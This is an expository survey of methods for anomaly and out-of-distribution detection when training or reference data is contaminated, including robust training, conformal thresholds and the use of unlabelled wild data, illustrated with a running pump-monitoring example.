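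Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, tested latent outlier exposure set to the correct contamination rate of 10%. One class of image was familiar and the other nine were unfamiliar. With Deep SVDD, a neural detector that learns to pack familiar inputs into a small sphere, the method raised the average AUROC from 84.6% to 86.9% on handwritten digits and from 85.5% to 91.0% on pictures of clothing. With an autoencoder, AUROC on the clothing pictures rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%.

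### Rejecting records batch by batch

Lee and colleagues' own method, adaptive and aggressive rejection (AAR), doesn't need the contamination rate. Networks usually train on small batches of records, and AAR decides separately for each batch which records to ignore. It uses the same median and MAD as the simple example at the start of this section, but applies them to the detector's scores:

τ_N = median + 3.5 × MAD / 0.6745

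For the first 15 passes through the data, while the scores are still unreliable, AAR ignores records that score above τ_N. After that, it also fits a mixture of two bell curves to the scores in each batch, one for familiar records and one for contaminants. It sets a second threshold, τ, at the score where the curves cross or the score 2.5 standard deviations above the familiar mean, whichever is higher. Records above τ_N still get a weight of zero, records between τ and τ_N get a weight of 0.1, and all others count in full.

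Suppose a batch of pump hours has a median score of 10 and a MAD of 2, so τ_N is about 20.4. If the familiar curve has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the curves cross at 16, then τ is 17.5. Training excludes an hour that scores 25, gives an hour that scores 19 a tenth of its normal weight, and gives an hour that scores 15 its full weight.

"Aggressive" means rejecting more records than are actually bad, which Lee and colleagues found gives better results. They measure the quality of a cut as the share of the familiar records' total score that survives it minus the share of the contaminants' total score that survives. In one experiment with the digit 6 as the familiar class and 10% contamination, rejecting the top 10% of scores gave a quality of 0.63 and an AUROC of 92.8%, while rejecting the top 20% gave 0.69 and 93.6%. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the top 10%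 includes some genuine sixes and misses some contaminants. Rejecting another 10% removes more contaminants, which helps more than losing the extra sixes hurts.

Even so, AAR recovers only part of the performance lost to contamination. On handwritten digits, 20% contamination cut an autoencoder's AUROC from 93.3% to 81.3%, and AAR raised it to 85.0%, recovering 31% of the loss. Across the three detectors and two image collections that Lee and colleagues tested, AAR recovered between 31% and 55% of the loss. For the autoencoder on digits, always rejecting the top 20% did about as well, at 84.9%, but that fixed share happened to match the true contamination rate.

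AAR and latent outlier exposure both depend on contaminants scoring higher than familiar records during training. Lee and colleagues' tests on thirty collections of tabular data suggest that this can fail. At 20% contamination, AAR raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 56.2% to 65.5%, but on six collections the result was still below 50%, which is worse than guessing. On one of these, a collection of wine measurements, it was 13%. The contaminants were noisy copies of the test anomalies, so they probably got low scores too. In that case, rejecting high-scoring records would mostly remove good data.

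### Reweighting around an existing detector

Li, Kang and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, describe a similar method that can be used with almost any detector and also estimates the contamination rate. After each round of training, the detector scores the whole pool, and a smooth curve converts each score into a weight for the next round. The weight is close to 1 for records that look familiar and close to 0 for those that look unfamiliar. The estimated contamination rate sets the curve's midpoint. Records near the midpoint get intermediate weights because the detector is most likely to be wrong about them.

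All the weights start at 1 and gradually move towards this curve. Li and colleagues argue that networks learn simple, common patterns first, so contaminants do little harm early on and the scores become more reliable as training continues. Training stops when the estimated rate stabilises. An earlier reweighting method, iterative anomaly detection, centred its curve on the median score, as if half the pool were always contaminated.

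Some detectors also train on artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs. For these detectors, the weights range from 1 to −1, so a suspected contaminant is used as a real example of what to reject.

The supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* reports tests in which digits were familiar and letters were unfamiliar. On clean data, a VAE-based detector scored an AUROC of 100%. The results on contaminated data were:

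| Letters in the training pool | No protection | Iterative anomaly detection | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.1% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| 2% | 75.7% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 59.2% | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 65.9% | 69.8% |

The method recovered about 60% of the loss at 1% contamination, but only 37% at 10%. The VOS detector, which uses the negative weights, did better at 10% contamination, improving from 60.5% to 79.9%.

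On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, recovery was nearly complete. With 1% contamination from plant and animal pictures, a classifier-based detector improved from 60.4% to 64.8%, compared with 65.3% on clean data. But that detector was weak even without contamination, so there was less to recover.

The estimates of the contamination rate were also good, generally within a percentage point when the true rate was 1%, 2% or 5%. The contaminants in these tests came from a different collection of images, so they were probably easier to count than the hours when a pump is worn, because a pump goes from healthy to worn gradually.

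### Evidence from outside the pool

All of these methods have to judge the pool using a detector that learned from the pool. Patra and Ben Taieb avoid this problem by leaving the trained detector alone and correcting its scores with a separate source of evidence. Their method, EPHAD, needs no access to the training data or the training process, so a factory could use it on a detector bought from a supplier. If s(x) is the detector's familiarity score and T(x) is an independent score that is higher for inputs more likely to be normal, the corrected score is

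s(x) + T(x)/β

where a small β puts more trust in the evidence. For a detector based on densities, this is the same as multiplying the learned density p(x) by exp(T(x)/β) and dividing by a constant Z, so that the total probability is still one.

The flexible density model from the earlier example shows the effect. With 2% contamination, it gave the worn bearing's reading of 6 a density of 0.016, well above the cutoff of 0.0044. Suppose a technician can supply a sound test that gives T = 1 to healthy pumps and T = 0 to worn ones. With β = 0.5, which is EPHAD's default, healthy hours get multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39 and worn ones by 1. The constant is

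Z = 0.98 × 7.39 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 7.26

The density at 6 drops to 0.016/7.26, or about 0.0022, and the detector flags the reading again. If the sound test can't distinguish the worn pump from a healthy one, T is 1 for both and nothing changes.

Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the correction brings the learned density closer to the true familiar density, as measured by KL divergence, exactly when the average of T(x)/β over *familiar* inputs exceeds log Z. In the example, the average is 2 and log Z is 1.983, so the condition holds. An engineer can't check this without knowing which inputs are familiar, so in practice the method relies on good enough evidence.

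For images, the evidence came from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. Patra and Ben Taieb used CLIP to compare each image with descriptions of normal and damaged objects. They trained all of their detectors on data with 10% contamination. On CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC of a detector called CFLOW from 65.5% to 97.4%. But CLIP alone scored 98.6%, higher than every combination they tried, so adding a contaminated detector to CLIP lowered the score.

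The industrial images are a more useful test. On one collection, the correction raised the PatchCore detector's score from 70.5% to 86.5%, just above CLIP's 86.3%. On another, RealIAD, CLIP alone scored only 65.7%, and the correction lowered a good detector's score from 89.1% to 69.4%. With an automatic rule for choosing β, which favours whichever source is more confident, the score still fell to 72.8%.

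Li and colleagues also object that CLIP uses a lot of computing power, varies greatly in accuracy between categories, and needs names for the familiar classes, which a collection of scans labelled only "normal" doesn't provide. For tabular data, Patra and Ben Taieb instead ran standard outlier detectors, such as the local outlier factor, on the test inputs themselves. As before, such detectors could miss a new fault that produced many similar hours at once.

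### A few confirmed faults

Another outside source is a handful of examples that somebody has checked. Das and Bhuyan (2026), in *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, train on a possibly contaminated pool of images, a few confirmed anomalies, and artificial anomalies made by blending irregular patches of other pictures into the images. The detector learns to give normal images scores near the centre of a reference bell curve and anomalies scores far above it. If Z(x) is the number of standard deviations above the centre, and p(x) is the estimated probability that the image is anomalous, the loss is

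(1 − p(x)) |Z(x)| + p(x) max(0, γ − Z(x))

where γ is the margin that anomalies should exceed. The loss depends on p(x) rather than on the recorded label, so a contaminant that the network recognises doesn't have to be pulled towards the centre. Training also gives less weight to images with a high loss, because their labels are more likely to be wrong, and limits how uneven the weights can become. This removes the need to know the contamination rate, but it again relies on contaminants being hard for the model to fit.

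The final score combines three cues: the deviation Z, the network's uncertainty about p, and the most suspicious pixels in a map of likely defects. The detector scales each cue to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted geometric mean, so a single low value lowers the score sharply. With equal weights, values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, where an ordinary average would give 0.63. This helps suppress false alarms that come from a single cue.

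The uncertainty cue could also hide obvious faults, because uncertainty is greatest when p is 0.5 and falls as p approaches 1. Before scaling, an image to which the network assigns a 99% probability of being anomalous gets an uncertainty score about a tenth as high as an ambiguous one. The cue is therefore useful only if the network's predictions for real anomalies remain uncertain, or if the cue's weight is small.

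Das and Bhuyan report that their method detected anomalies better than competing methods on two industrial benchmarks at various levels of contamination. The confirmed examples help most with faults that resemble them. Patra and Ben Taieb point out that such methods become less effective when the anomalies seen in training don't match those that occur in use.

### What robustness costs when the data is clean

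A method that ignores suspicious records will sometimes ignore good ones, and when the data is clean, every record it ignores is good. The table compares the AUROC of several detectors with and without protection, on contaminated and clean data. The first four rows come from Lee and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, and the last from Li and colleagues' test on ImageNet.

| Protection and detector | Contamination rate | Contaminated: without → with | Clean: without → with |
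|---|---|---|---|
| AAR, autoencoder | 10% | 86.6% → 89.2% | 93.3% → 92.9% |
| AAR, Deep SVDD | 10% | 84.6% → 87.6% | 92.7% → 91.1% |
| Latent outlier exposure, Deep SVDD | 10% | 84.6% → 86.9% | 92.7% → 84.6% |
| Always reject the top 20%, autoencoder with memory | 20% | 78.0% → 81.9% | 92.8% → 88.2% |
| Li and colleagues' reweighting, classifier-based detector | 1% | 60.4% → 64.8% | 65.3% → 65.3% |

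Using latent outlier exposure on clean data harmed the Deep SVDD detector as much as 10% contamination did without it. Lee and colleagues kept the method's assumed contamination rate at 10%, so on clean data it trained the detector to reject a tenth of the familiar digits. The harm was much smaller for methods that adapt to the pool. Li and colleagues' reweighting never lost more than 0.1 points in their clean tests, and AAR slightly improved the autoencoder trained on clean clothing images, from 88.4% to 88.7%.

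An engineer who doesn't know whether the pool is clean can use these figures to decide whether to use a robust method. Suppose the pool is either clean or 10% contaminated, and the engineer cares only about average AUROC. With Deep SVDD, latent outlier exposure gains 2.3 points if the pool is contaminated and loses 8.1 if it is clean, so it is worth using only if the chance of contamination is above 78%. For AAR, the break-even point is 35% with Deep SVDD and 13% with the autoencoder. The pump's engineer would probably put the chance of *some* contamination higher than either figure, because the maintenance logs are imperfect and bearings wear out gradually. But the contamination rate may well be closer to 1% than to 10%, in which case AAR could gain less and its break-even point could be higher.

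## The view that a statistical guarantee survives mild corruption

While robust training tries to improve the detector's scores, another group of researchers, mostly statisticians, takes the scores as given and works on the threshold. They argue that ranking each new score against a reference set keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, even if the set contains a few unfamiliar examples. This contamination makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs, but checking a few dozen reference examples by hand can restore much of its ability to detect them. The main source for this view is *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025).

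### Ranking a new input against the reference set

The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that attach error rates to the output of any model. The detector gives each record X_i in a reference set of n held-out records an unfamiliarity score s(X_i). For a new input X, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference records with s(X_i) ≥ s(X)) / (n + 1)

The engineer chooses a target false-alarm rate α and flags X when p ≤ α. In the earlier example, twenty healthy hours had scores of 1 through 20. A new hour with a score of 25 is higher than all of them, so its p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the engineer flags it at a 5% target. An hour with a score of 19.5 has one reference hour above it, so its p-value is 2/21, or 9.5%, and the engineer doesn't flag it.

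If the reference set is clean, the probability of flagging a familiar input is at most α for any detector and any data distribution. A new familiar input comes from the same distribution as the n reference records, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The p-value is that place, counted from the top, divided by n + 1, so it is at most α with probability at most α. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at least α − 1/(n + 1), so with 10,000 reference records a 1% target gives a rate between 0.99% and 1%.

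*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds on average over possible reference sets as well as possible inputs. With only 100 reference records and a 1% target, about 13% of engineers who followed the procedure would have an actual false-alarm rate above 2%. Detection also depends heavily on the detector's quality. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the guarantee, but at a 1% target it would catch only 1% of faults.

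### What contaminants do to the false-alarm rate

Now suppose the reference set holds n₀ familiar records and n₁ contaminants. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α is the same as flagging scores above a threshold Q. To find Q, the engineer sorts the reference scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Lemma 2.2 of Bashari and colleagues then gives

P(false alarm) ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)])

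F₁(Q) is the share of contaminants that score at or below the threshold Q, and E averages it over possible reference sets. The fraction n₁/(n₀ + 1) is roughly the ratio of contaminants to familiar records. About 1 − α of the whole reference set scores at or below Q, and the last bracket compares the contaminants' share with that figure. If the contaminants' share is smaller, the bracket is positive and false alarms fall below the target, but if it is larger, the bracket is negative and false alarms can exceed the target.

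About α(n + 1) scores can lie above the threshold, and each high-scoring contaminant leaves room for one fewer familiar score there. A new familiar input's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n₀ + 1 familiar scores, so its chance of triggering an alarm is the number of familiar scores that can still lie above the threshold, divided by n₀ + 1.

Bashari and colleagues expect the bracket to be positive in most applications, because a reasonably accurate detector gives contaminants high scores unless someone designed them to score low.

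### A threshold in the middle of the contaminants

Suppose the pump's reference set has 10,000 hours, of which 200 come from worn pumps and outscore every healthy hour. The target is 1%. The threshold Q is then the 9,901st lowest score. Healthy hours fill the first 9,800 positions, so Q is the score of the 101st worn-pump hour, and F₁(Q) is 101/200, or 0.505. The lemma gives

0.01 − (200/9,801) × (0.99 − 0.505) ≈ 0.0001

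False alarms fall from one healthy hour in 100 to at most about one in 10,000. But a new hour from a similarly worn pump now has to outscore 101 of the 200 old ones, and about half won't. With a clean reference set, the same detector would have caught all of them.

The loss depends on how the target compares with the contamination rate, which is 2% here:

| Target false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Similar worn-pump hours that the detector catches |
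|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at most 0.01% | 5% |
| 1% | at most 0.01% | 50% |
| 5% | 3.1% | all |

At a 5% target false-alarm rate, there are more than enough places above the threshold for all 200 contaminants. At 0.1%, there are only about ten, and contaminants fill nearly all of them. Contamination therefore does the most harm to operators who can tolerate very few false alarms.

Whether this is a safe way to fail depends on which error is worse. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, apply the same result to particle physics, where a false alarm could become a false claim of discovery. In their simulated data, 5% contamination cuts a 5% false-alarm rate to about 0.9%, and they conclude that the method "fails safe". That is reasonable for a physicist, who can look for a missed signal again with more data.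 For the pump's operator, missed detections become more common, and one of them can injure somebody.

The operator can check for corruption by counting alarms. Araz and Spannowsky explain that the p-values of familiar inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the reference set is sound. At a 1% target, a healthy pump should therefore cause about 88 alarms in a year of 8,760 hours. If it causes only one, something is probably wrong with the reference set.

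### Deleting high scores, or checking them first

The simplest remedy, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, is to delete the highest-scoring reference records. In the example, deleting the top 200 scores would work perfectly because they all belong to worn pumps.

Real scores overlap more than that. Suppose only 100 of the worn-pump hours outscore the healthy ones, and the other 100 score like ordinary healthy hours. Deleting the top 200 also removes the 100 highest-scoring healthy hours, which show the engineer how odd a healthy pump can look. The threshold drops too far, and about 2% of healthy hours trigger an alarm, twice the target. If the reference set had been clean, deleting 200 hours would have raised the rate to about 3%.

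Rejecting too many records helped Lee and colleagues when *training* a detector, but in a reference set the unusual familiar records determine the threshold.

Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim instead. A technician checks the m highest-scoring reference records, and the engineer deletes only the unfamiliar ones. In the example with 200 high-scoring worn-pump hours, 50 checks would find 50 of them. The threshold would drop to the 52nd lowest of the original 200 scores, and the detector would catch about 74% of similar hours instead of 50%. With 100 checks, it would catch 99%. The technician doesn't have to find all 200, because a 1% target leaves room for about 100 scores above the threshold.

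Selecting the highest-scoring records for checking could invalidate the ranking argument, since the engineer then knows the true status of those records but not of the rest. The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows that this selection adds at most 1/(n₀ + 1) to the bound on false alarms if m is at most α(n + 1). In the example, that condition allows up to 100 checks, and the bound rises by about 0.01 percentage points.

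### Results on nine datasets

Bashari and colleagues tested these methods on three tabular datasets and six image datasets, with 100 random splits of each. In the image tests, the familiar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from six other collections, including house numbers, handwritten digits and textures. Each reference set held 3,000 images, and the researchers simulated a person's checks by looking up the true labels of the 50 highest-scoring images. The table averages results across the six image datasets at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Each cell gives the actual false-alarm rate, then the share of unfamiliar images the detector caught.

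| Reference set | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, no cleaning | 0.8%, 21% | 0.5%, 16% | 0.4%, 12% |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7%, 34% | 2.7%, 44% | 3.6%, 50% |
| Label-Trim, 50 checks | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 24% | 0.8%, 22% |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 25% | 0.9%, 24% |

These results support both parts of the view. Contamination never raised the false alarm rate above the target, and at 5% contamination, 50 checks recovered about four fifths of the lost detection.

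Naive-Trim caught the most unfamiliar images, but only because it lowered the threshold without the operator's knowledge. An engineer who can accept more false alarms could choose a higher target instead. At 3% contamination, using a clean reference set and a 3% target caught 46% of unfamiliar images with a 2.9% false alarm rate, about the same as Naive-Trim at a nominal 1% target. Even with no cleaning, a 3% target caught 37% with a 1.9% false alarm rate.

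The tabular results were similar. On the "shuttle" dataset, with 3% contamination and a 2% target, 40 to 50 checks brought detection almost to the level achieved with a clean reference set. Label-Trim became less effective as contamination rose, partly because the detector had trained on equally contaminated data and got worse at ranking the contaminants near the top.

Imperfectly cleaning a large reference set is better than relying on a small, perfectly clean one. Bashari and colleagues also tried the second approach, using the 50 checks on randomly chosen records and keeping only those confirmed as familiar. With at most 50 reference records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so this method can never flag anything at a 1% target.

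The last row of the table also shows how much cleaning can achieve. Even with a perfect reference set, the detector missed about three quarters of the unfamiliar images, so most of the misses came from its scores. The image tests also exposed those scores to little contamination. The detector took its features from a network that had already finished training, and the contaminated training images affected only a cap on the feature values, so the detector had little opportunity to learn to treat the contaminants as normal.

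### When the detector scores contaminants as normal

Suppose instead that worn-pump hours also got into the normal pool, and the detector learned to give them low scores. All 200 contaminants in the reference set now fall below the threshold, so F₁(Q) is 1 and the lemma gives

0.01 − (200/9,801) × (0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.0102

The bound on false alarms rises only from 1% to 1.02%, but the detector misses nearly every hour of this kind. The guarantee covers familiar inputs, and the detector still ranks those correctly relative to one another.

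The other safeguards fail too. A healthy pump still causes about 88 alarms a year, so the alarm rate looks right. If a technician checks the 50 highest-scoring reference hours, all of them are healthy, so Label-Trim deletes nothing. The engineer could easily take that as evidence that the reference set is clean.

More generally, if contaminants are mixed into an otherwise random sample of familiar records, those with low scores can raise the false-alarm rate by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − contamination rate). At 10% contamination, a detector set for 1% false alarms could produce up to about 1.11%. In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) tested the more common form of conformal prediction, which outputs a range of values that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. A fifth of the reference records were contaminants with unusually small prediction errors,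 which made the ranges too narrow. The ranges missed the true answer 12.9% of the time instead of 10%, close to the approximate limit of 12.5%.

The claim that false alarms stay controlled is therefore very strong, but it is poor evidence that a detector is safe.

### Doing without a technician

Because expert checks are expensive, several later papers try to manage with fewer labels or none.

Wang asks when deleting suspicious reference records helps. Suppose a separate anomaly score keeps a share p_c of the clean records and a share p_d of the contaminants. Then a contamination rate of e becomes

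e′ = e·p_d / [(1 − e)·p_c + e·p_d]

If e is 20% and the score keeps 95% of clean records but only 1% of contaminants, the contamination rate falls to about 0.3%, but it stays at 20% if the score keeps 95% of both. In Wang's simulation the contaminants were easy to separate, and deleting them raised the share of ranges that contained the true answer from 87.1% to 89.5%, compared with 89.8% for clean data. But in a test on US census records, with Californians as the familiar group and people from Texas, New York and Florida as contaminants, three standard anomaly scores kept about 95% of each group, so deleting records had almost no benefit.

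*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deletes the top 2% of reference scores without checking them, on the grounds that anomalies in city traffic rarely exceed that share. The bound on the false alarm rate is then α + 0.04 rather than α, so a 1% target permits false alarms on up to 5% of normal inputs.

A small set of verified records can also limit the errors caused by a large doubtful one. Bashari, Lee and colleagues designed such a method for synthetic data in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), but it works with any extra data of unknown quality. The method flags an input if the clean set alone justifies it at level α, or if the pooled data justifies it at level α and the clean set justifies it at a looser level, α + ε.

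Suppose the engineer has 50 verified hours, the 10,000 doubtful ones, a target of 1% and an ε of 2%. Fifty verified hours are too few to justify any alarm at 1%. At 3%, the target plus ε, they justify one for any hour that scores higher than all 50, and the detector then raises an alarm if the score also exceeds the pooled threshold. The false alarm rate can't exceed 3%, however bad the 10,000 hours are. But the pooled threshold still falls among the scores of the worn-pump hours, so the detector would miss about half of similar hours.

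### When familiar inputs change

All of these guarantees assume that future familiar inputs resemble the familiar part of the reference set. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this assumption in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19.4% on test data, because the familiar inputs had become more variable. This error is much larger than the lemma allows for contaminants, and is in the opposite direction from the usual effect of contamination.

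Balachandran resets the threshold using unlabelled inputs from deployment, allowing for the estimated share of unfamiliar ones. In tests where drift had pushed up false alarms, this lowered the false alarm rate to 4.2% on average. It typically kept about 67% of the detection that a threshold set on correctly labelled test data would give. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because without labels a drift in familiar inputs can look exactly like the arrival of unfamiliar ones. Balachandran proves that if 5% of inputs are unfamiliar and the target false alarm rate is 10%, no method without labels can guarantee more than 69% detection.

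Damaged measurements can also break the guarantee. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) studies a related method, which picks out promising cases by comparing them with past outcomes, and tests it by adding random errors to those outcomes. Errors that raised the recorded outcomes on average pushed the share of false discoveries well above its target, while errors that lowered them took away much of the method's power to find good cases. Even errors that averaged zero cut that power by more than 20%.

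### Deliberate tampering

A saboteur who can only add reference records has little influence over false alarms, for the reason just given. One who can replace records has more, and could raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 3% by swapping the 200 highest-scoring healthy hours for low-scoring ones. A saboteur may not need access to the reference set. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025) raised the share of false discoveries by altering only the test inputs.

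*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an adversary who can alter up to k reference records by a limited amount. It works out the most damaging change and makes the prediction sets large enough to withstand it. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) extends the protection to adversaries who add, change or delete records in both the training data and the reference set.

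Both methods protect the guarantee that the set contains the true answer, which corresponds to a guarantee on a detector's false-alarm rate. Protecting the pump detector in the same way would mean raising its threshold, so it would miss more faults. That would help a saboteur who wanted to hide a fault.

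## The view that mixed, unlabelled data is an advantage

Robust training and conformal thresholds are both meant to limit the harm from contamination. Another line of research makes use of contaminated samples, because they contain examples of what the detector should find. An engineer who has a clean sample and knows that another is mixed can compare the two to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like, even though none are labelled.

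For the pump, the clean sample could be the hours just after an overhaul in which a technician inspected every part. The mixed sample could be the 10,000 hours the pump has run since. The engineer doesn't know which of those hours were faulty, or how many.

### Comparing a clean sample with a mixed one

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) worked out the theory in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. Their goal is to miss as few unfamiliar inputs as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a target α. If the engineer knew the density of familiar inputs, p_in, and of unfamiliar ones, p_out, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best detector. It flags an input x when the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) is above a threshold, which is set so that the false-alarm rate is α.

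The engineer has no pure sample of unfamiliar inputs, but does have the mixed one. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs in it, its density is (1 − π)p_in + πp_out. Dividing by p_in gives

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

The left side rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, so both rank inputs in the same order. Suppose one reading is 5 times as likely from a faulty pump as from a healthy one, and another is 50 times as likely. If π is 2%, the left side is 1.08 for the first and 1.98 for the second. If π is 10%, it is 1.4 and 5.9. The engineer can therefore rank readings without knowing π, as long as it is above zero. She doesn't need π to set the threshold either, because the clean sample is enough to measure false alarms.

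The engineer trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean records from mixed ones. The classifier will often be wrong, because most of the mixed records are healthy too, but only its ranking of the records matters.

In the earlier example, 2% of the normal pool came from worn bearings, so the flexible model assigned a density of 0.016 to a reading of 6 and accepted it. If the same records are in the mixed sample instead, the engineer divides 0.016 by the healthy density of 0.000000006 and gets about 2.6 million, compared with 0.98 for an ordinary healthy reading, so the reading of 6 now stands out.

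The comparison can also find faults where healthy readings are common. Suppose a sensor sometimes sticks, giving readings of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Healthy readings near 0.5 are common, so a detector that looks for low density will never flag the stuck ones. But only about 1% of healthy readings fall between 0.486 and 0.514, so the engineer would expect about 100 there in 10,000 healthy hours. If the sensor was stuck for 200 of those hours, the engineer would find about 267 readings in that range. Flagging all of them uses the full 1% false-alarm target and catches about 84% of the stuck hours. Blanchard and colleagues explain that a single novelty of this kind would look normal, and that only a large number of them can be detected.

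They also show that flagging inputs in low-density regions is the best choice only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar ones occur. Most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes this.

The method needs more data when the mixing rate, π, is low. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an error in separating the two samples can lead to an increase in missed novelties up to 1/π times as large. If a classifier accepts 0.2 percentage points more of the mixed sample as normal than the best possible classifier with the same false-alarm rate, it could miss 10 percentage points more of the faults when π is 2%, but only 1 point more when π is 20%. Reducing this error requires both samples to be large.

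### Training a network on wild data

In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks. They call the unlabelled inputs that a system receives after release *wild data*. This data costs almost nothing to collect and often resembles future inputs more closely than a set of outliers that researchers assemble in advance.

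WOODS trains a classifier and a detector together to minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts, subject to two constraints: the detector may flag at most 5% of the labelled familiar inputs, and the classifier's loss may not exceed twice its original value. Suppose 10% of the wild data is unfamiliar. The detector has to accept at least 95% of the familiar 90%, which is 85.5% of the wild data. It can get down to that minimum only by rejecting every unfamiliar input.

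The detector uses the energy score, and training pushes the scores of familiar inputs below zero and those of wild inputs above it. Counting accepted inputs gives a function with jumps, which networks can't learn from, so WOODS uses a smooth approximation. It adds a penalty for breaking either constraint and increases the penalty if the network still breaks that constraint after a full pass through the data.

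Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same factor of 1/π, but it requires a limit on how flexible the network is. Large networks can fit even random labels, so they may not meet this condition. The researchers conjecture that the network is limited enough if it starts as a trained classifier and has to keep its accuracy.

The WOODS paper tested its method with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data. In each experiment, images from one of five other collections made up 10% of the wild data, and the detector was then tested on that other collection. The average FPR95 was 11.5%, or 7.8% for a variant with a small separate network as the detector. It was 59.6% for the Mahalanobis score, the best method in the comparison that used no wild data. However, the paper chose settings using a set of images known to be unfamiliar, which an engineer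 with only unlabelled data would not have.

### Filtering the wild data first

Unlike WOODS, SAL ("separate and learn") decides which wild inputs are unfamiliar. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) first train a classifier on the labelled familiar data. For each wild input, they compute the gradient of the loss, using the classifier's predicted class as the label. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the fit to that input. They then subtract the average gradient of the labelled data. The result should be close to zero for familiar inputs and further from zero for unfamiliar ones.

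If the unfamiliar inputs mostly lie in one direction from zero, that direction will account for much of the spread in the wild data. SAL finds the direction v with the largest total squared projection, called the top singular vector, and gives each input the score

τ = (projection of its gradient onto v)²

Suppose each gradient has only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). An hour with a new fault and a gradient of (3, 4) has a projection of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and a score of 5² = 25. A healthy hour with a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) has a projection of 0.1 and a score of 0.01. SAL sets a threshold so that, for example, 95% of labelled familiar inputs score below it. Wild inputs that score above it become candidate outliers, and SAL then trains a second network to distinguish them from the labelled data.

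Du and colleagues prove limits on both of the filter's errors that hold with at least 90% probability. The filter wrongly selects only a small share of the familiar wild inputs if some classifier can fit the familiar data almost perfectly and both samples are large. It misses only a small share of the unfamiliar inputs if, in addition, the average gradient of the wild data is far enough from that of the familiar data. They also prove that the final detector is then close to the best one its network could represent.

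These conditions are demanding. The number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the network tested has far more weights than there were labelled images (25,000). The condition on the average gradient is also harder to meet when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because they barely move the average. If they become 100 times rarer, their gradients must lie roughly ten times further from those of familiar inputs. Du and colleagues report that the gradient condition held in their experiments.

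On the same CIFAR-100 test, SAL's average FPR95 was 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the better WOODS variant. These were the leading results in 2024. Most of the improvement came from Places365, a collection of scenes, where FPR95 fell from 29.6% to 3.5%.

The filter was much less accurate than the final detector. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of textures, it missed 30% of them and wrongly selected 3.7% of the familiar images. From 1,000 wild images, 100 of them textures, it would therefore select about 70 textures and 33 familiar images, so about a third of the "outliers" would be familiar. The detector trained on such a set still missed only 5.7% of textures in the test. Using the filter's score as the detector, without the second network, gave an average FPR95 of 33.6% across the five collections.

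### What newer methods add

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) also treats the mixed sample as a class. It gives every wild image the same extra label, the 101st class for CIFAR-100, and trains a network on all the data. The loss stays high for familiar wild images, because similar images in the clean set have different labels, but falls for unfamiliar ones, which cause no such conflict. A standard clustering method then splits the wild images into two groups by loss, without a manually chosen threshold.

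With 10% unfamiliar images, LoD averaged an FPR95 of 1.63%, slightly better than SAL's 1.88%. The gap was larger on harder tests that split a single collection into familiar and unfamiliar classes, where LoD averaged 13.4% and SAL 19.2%. On the hardest of these, which split the TinyImageNet collection, LoD missed 47.6% of the unfamiliar images. The near-perfect scores on the first tests therefore depend partly on how easy it is to tell one image collection from another.

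Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, filter with medians instead. Their method repeatedly removes wild images, choosing those that leave the median gradient of the remaining wild images closest to the average gradient of the clean data. They argue that WOODS and SAL assume a fixed share of unfamiliar inputs in every training batch, whereas real data is mixed at random.

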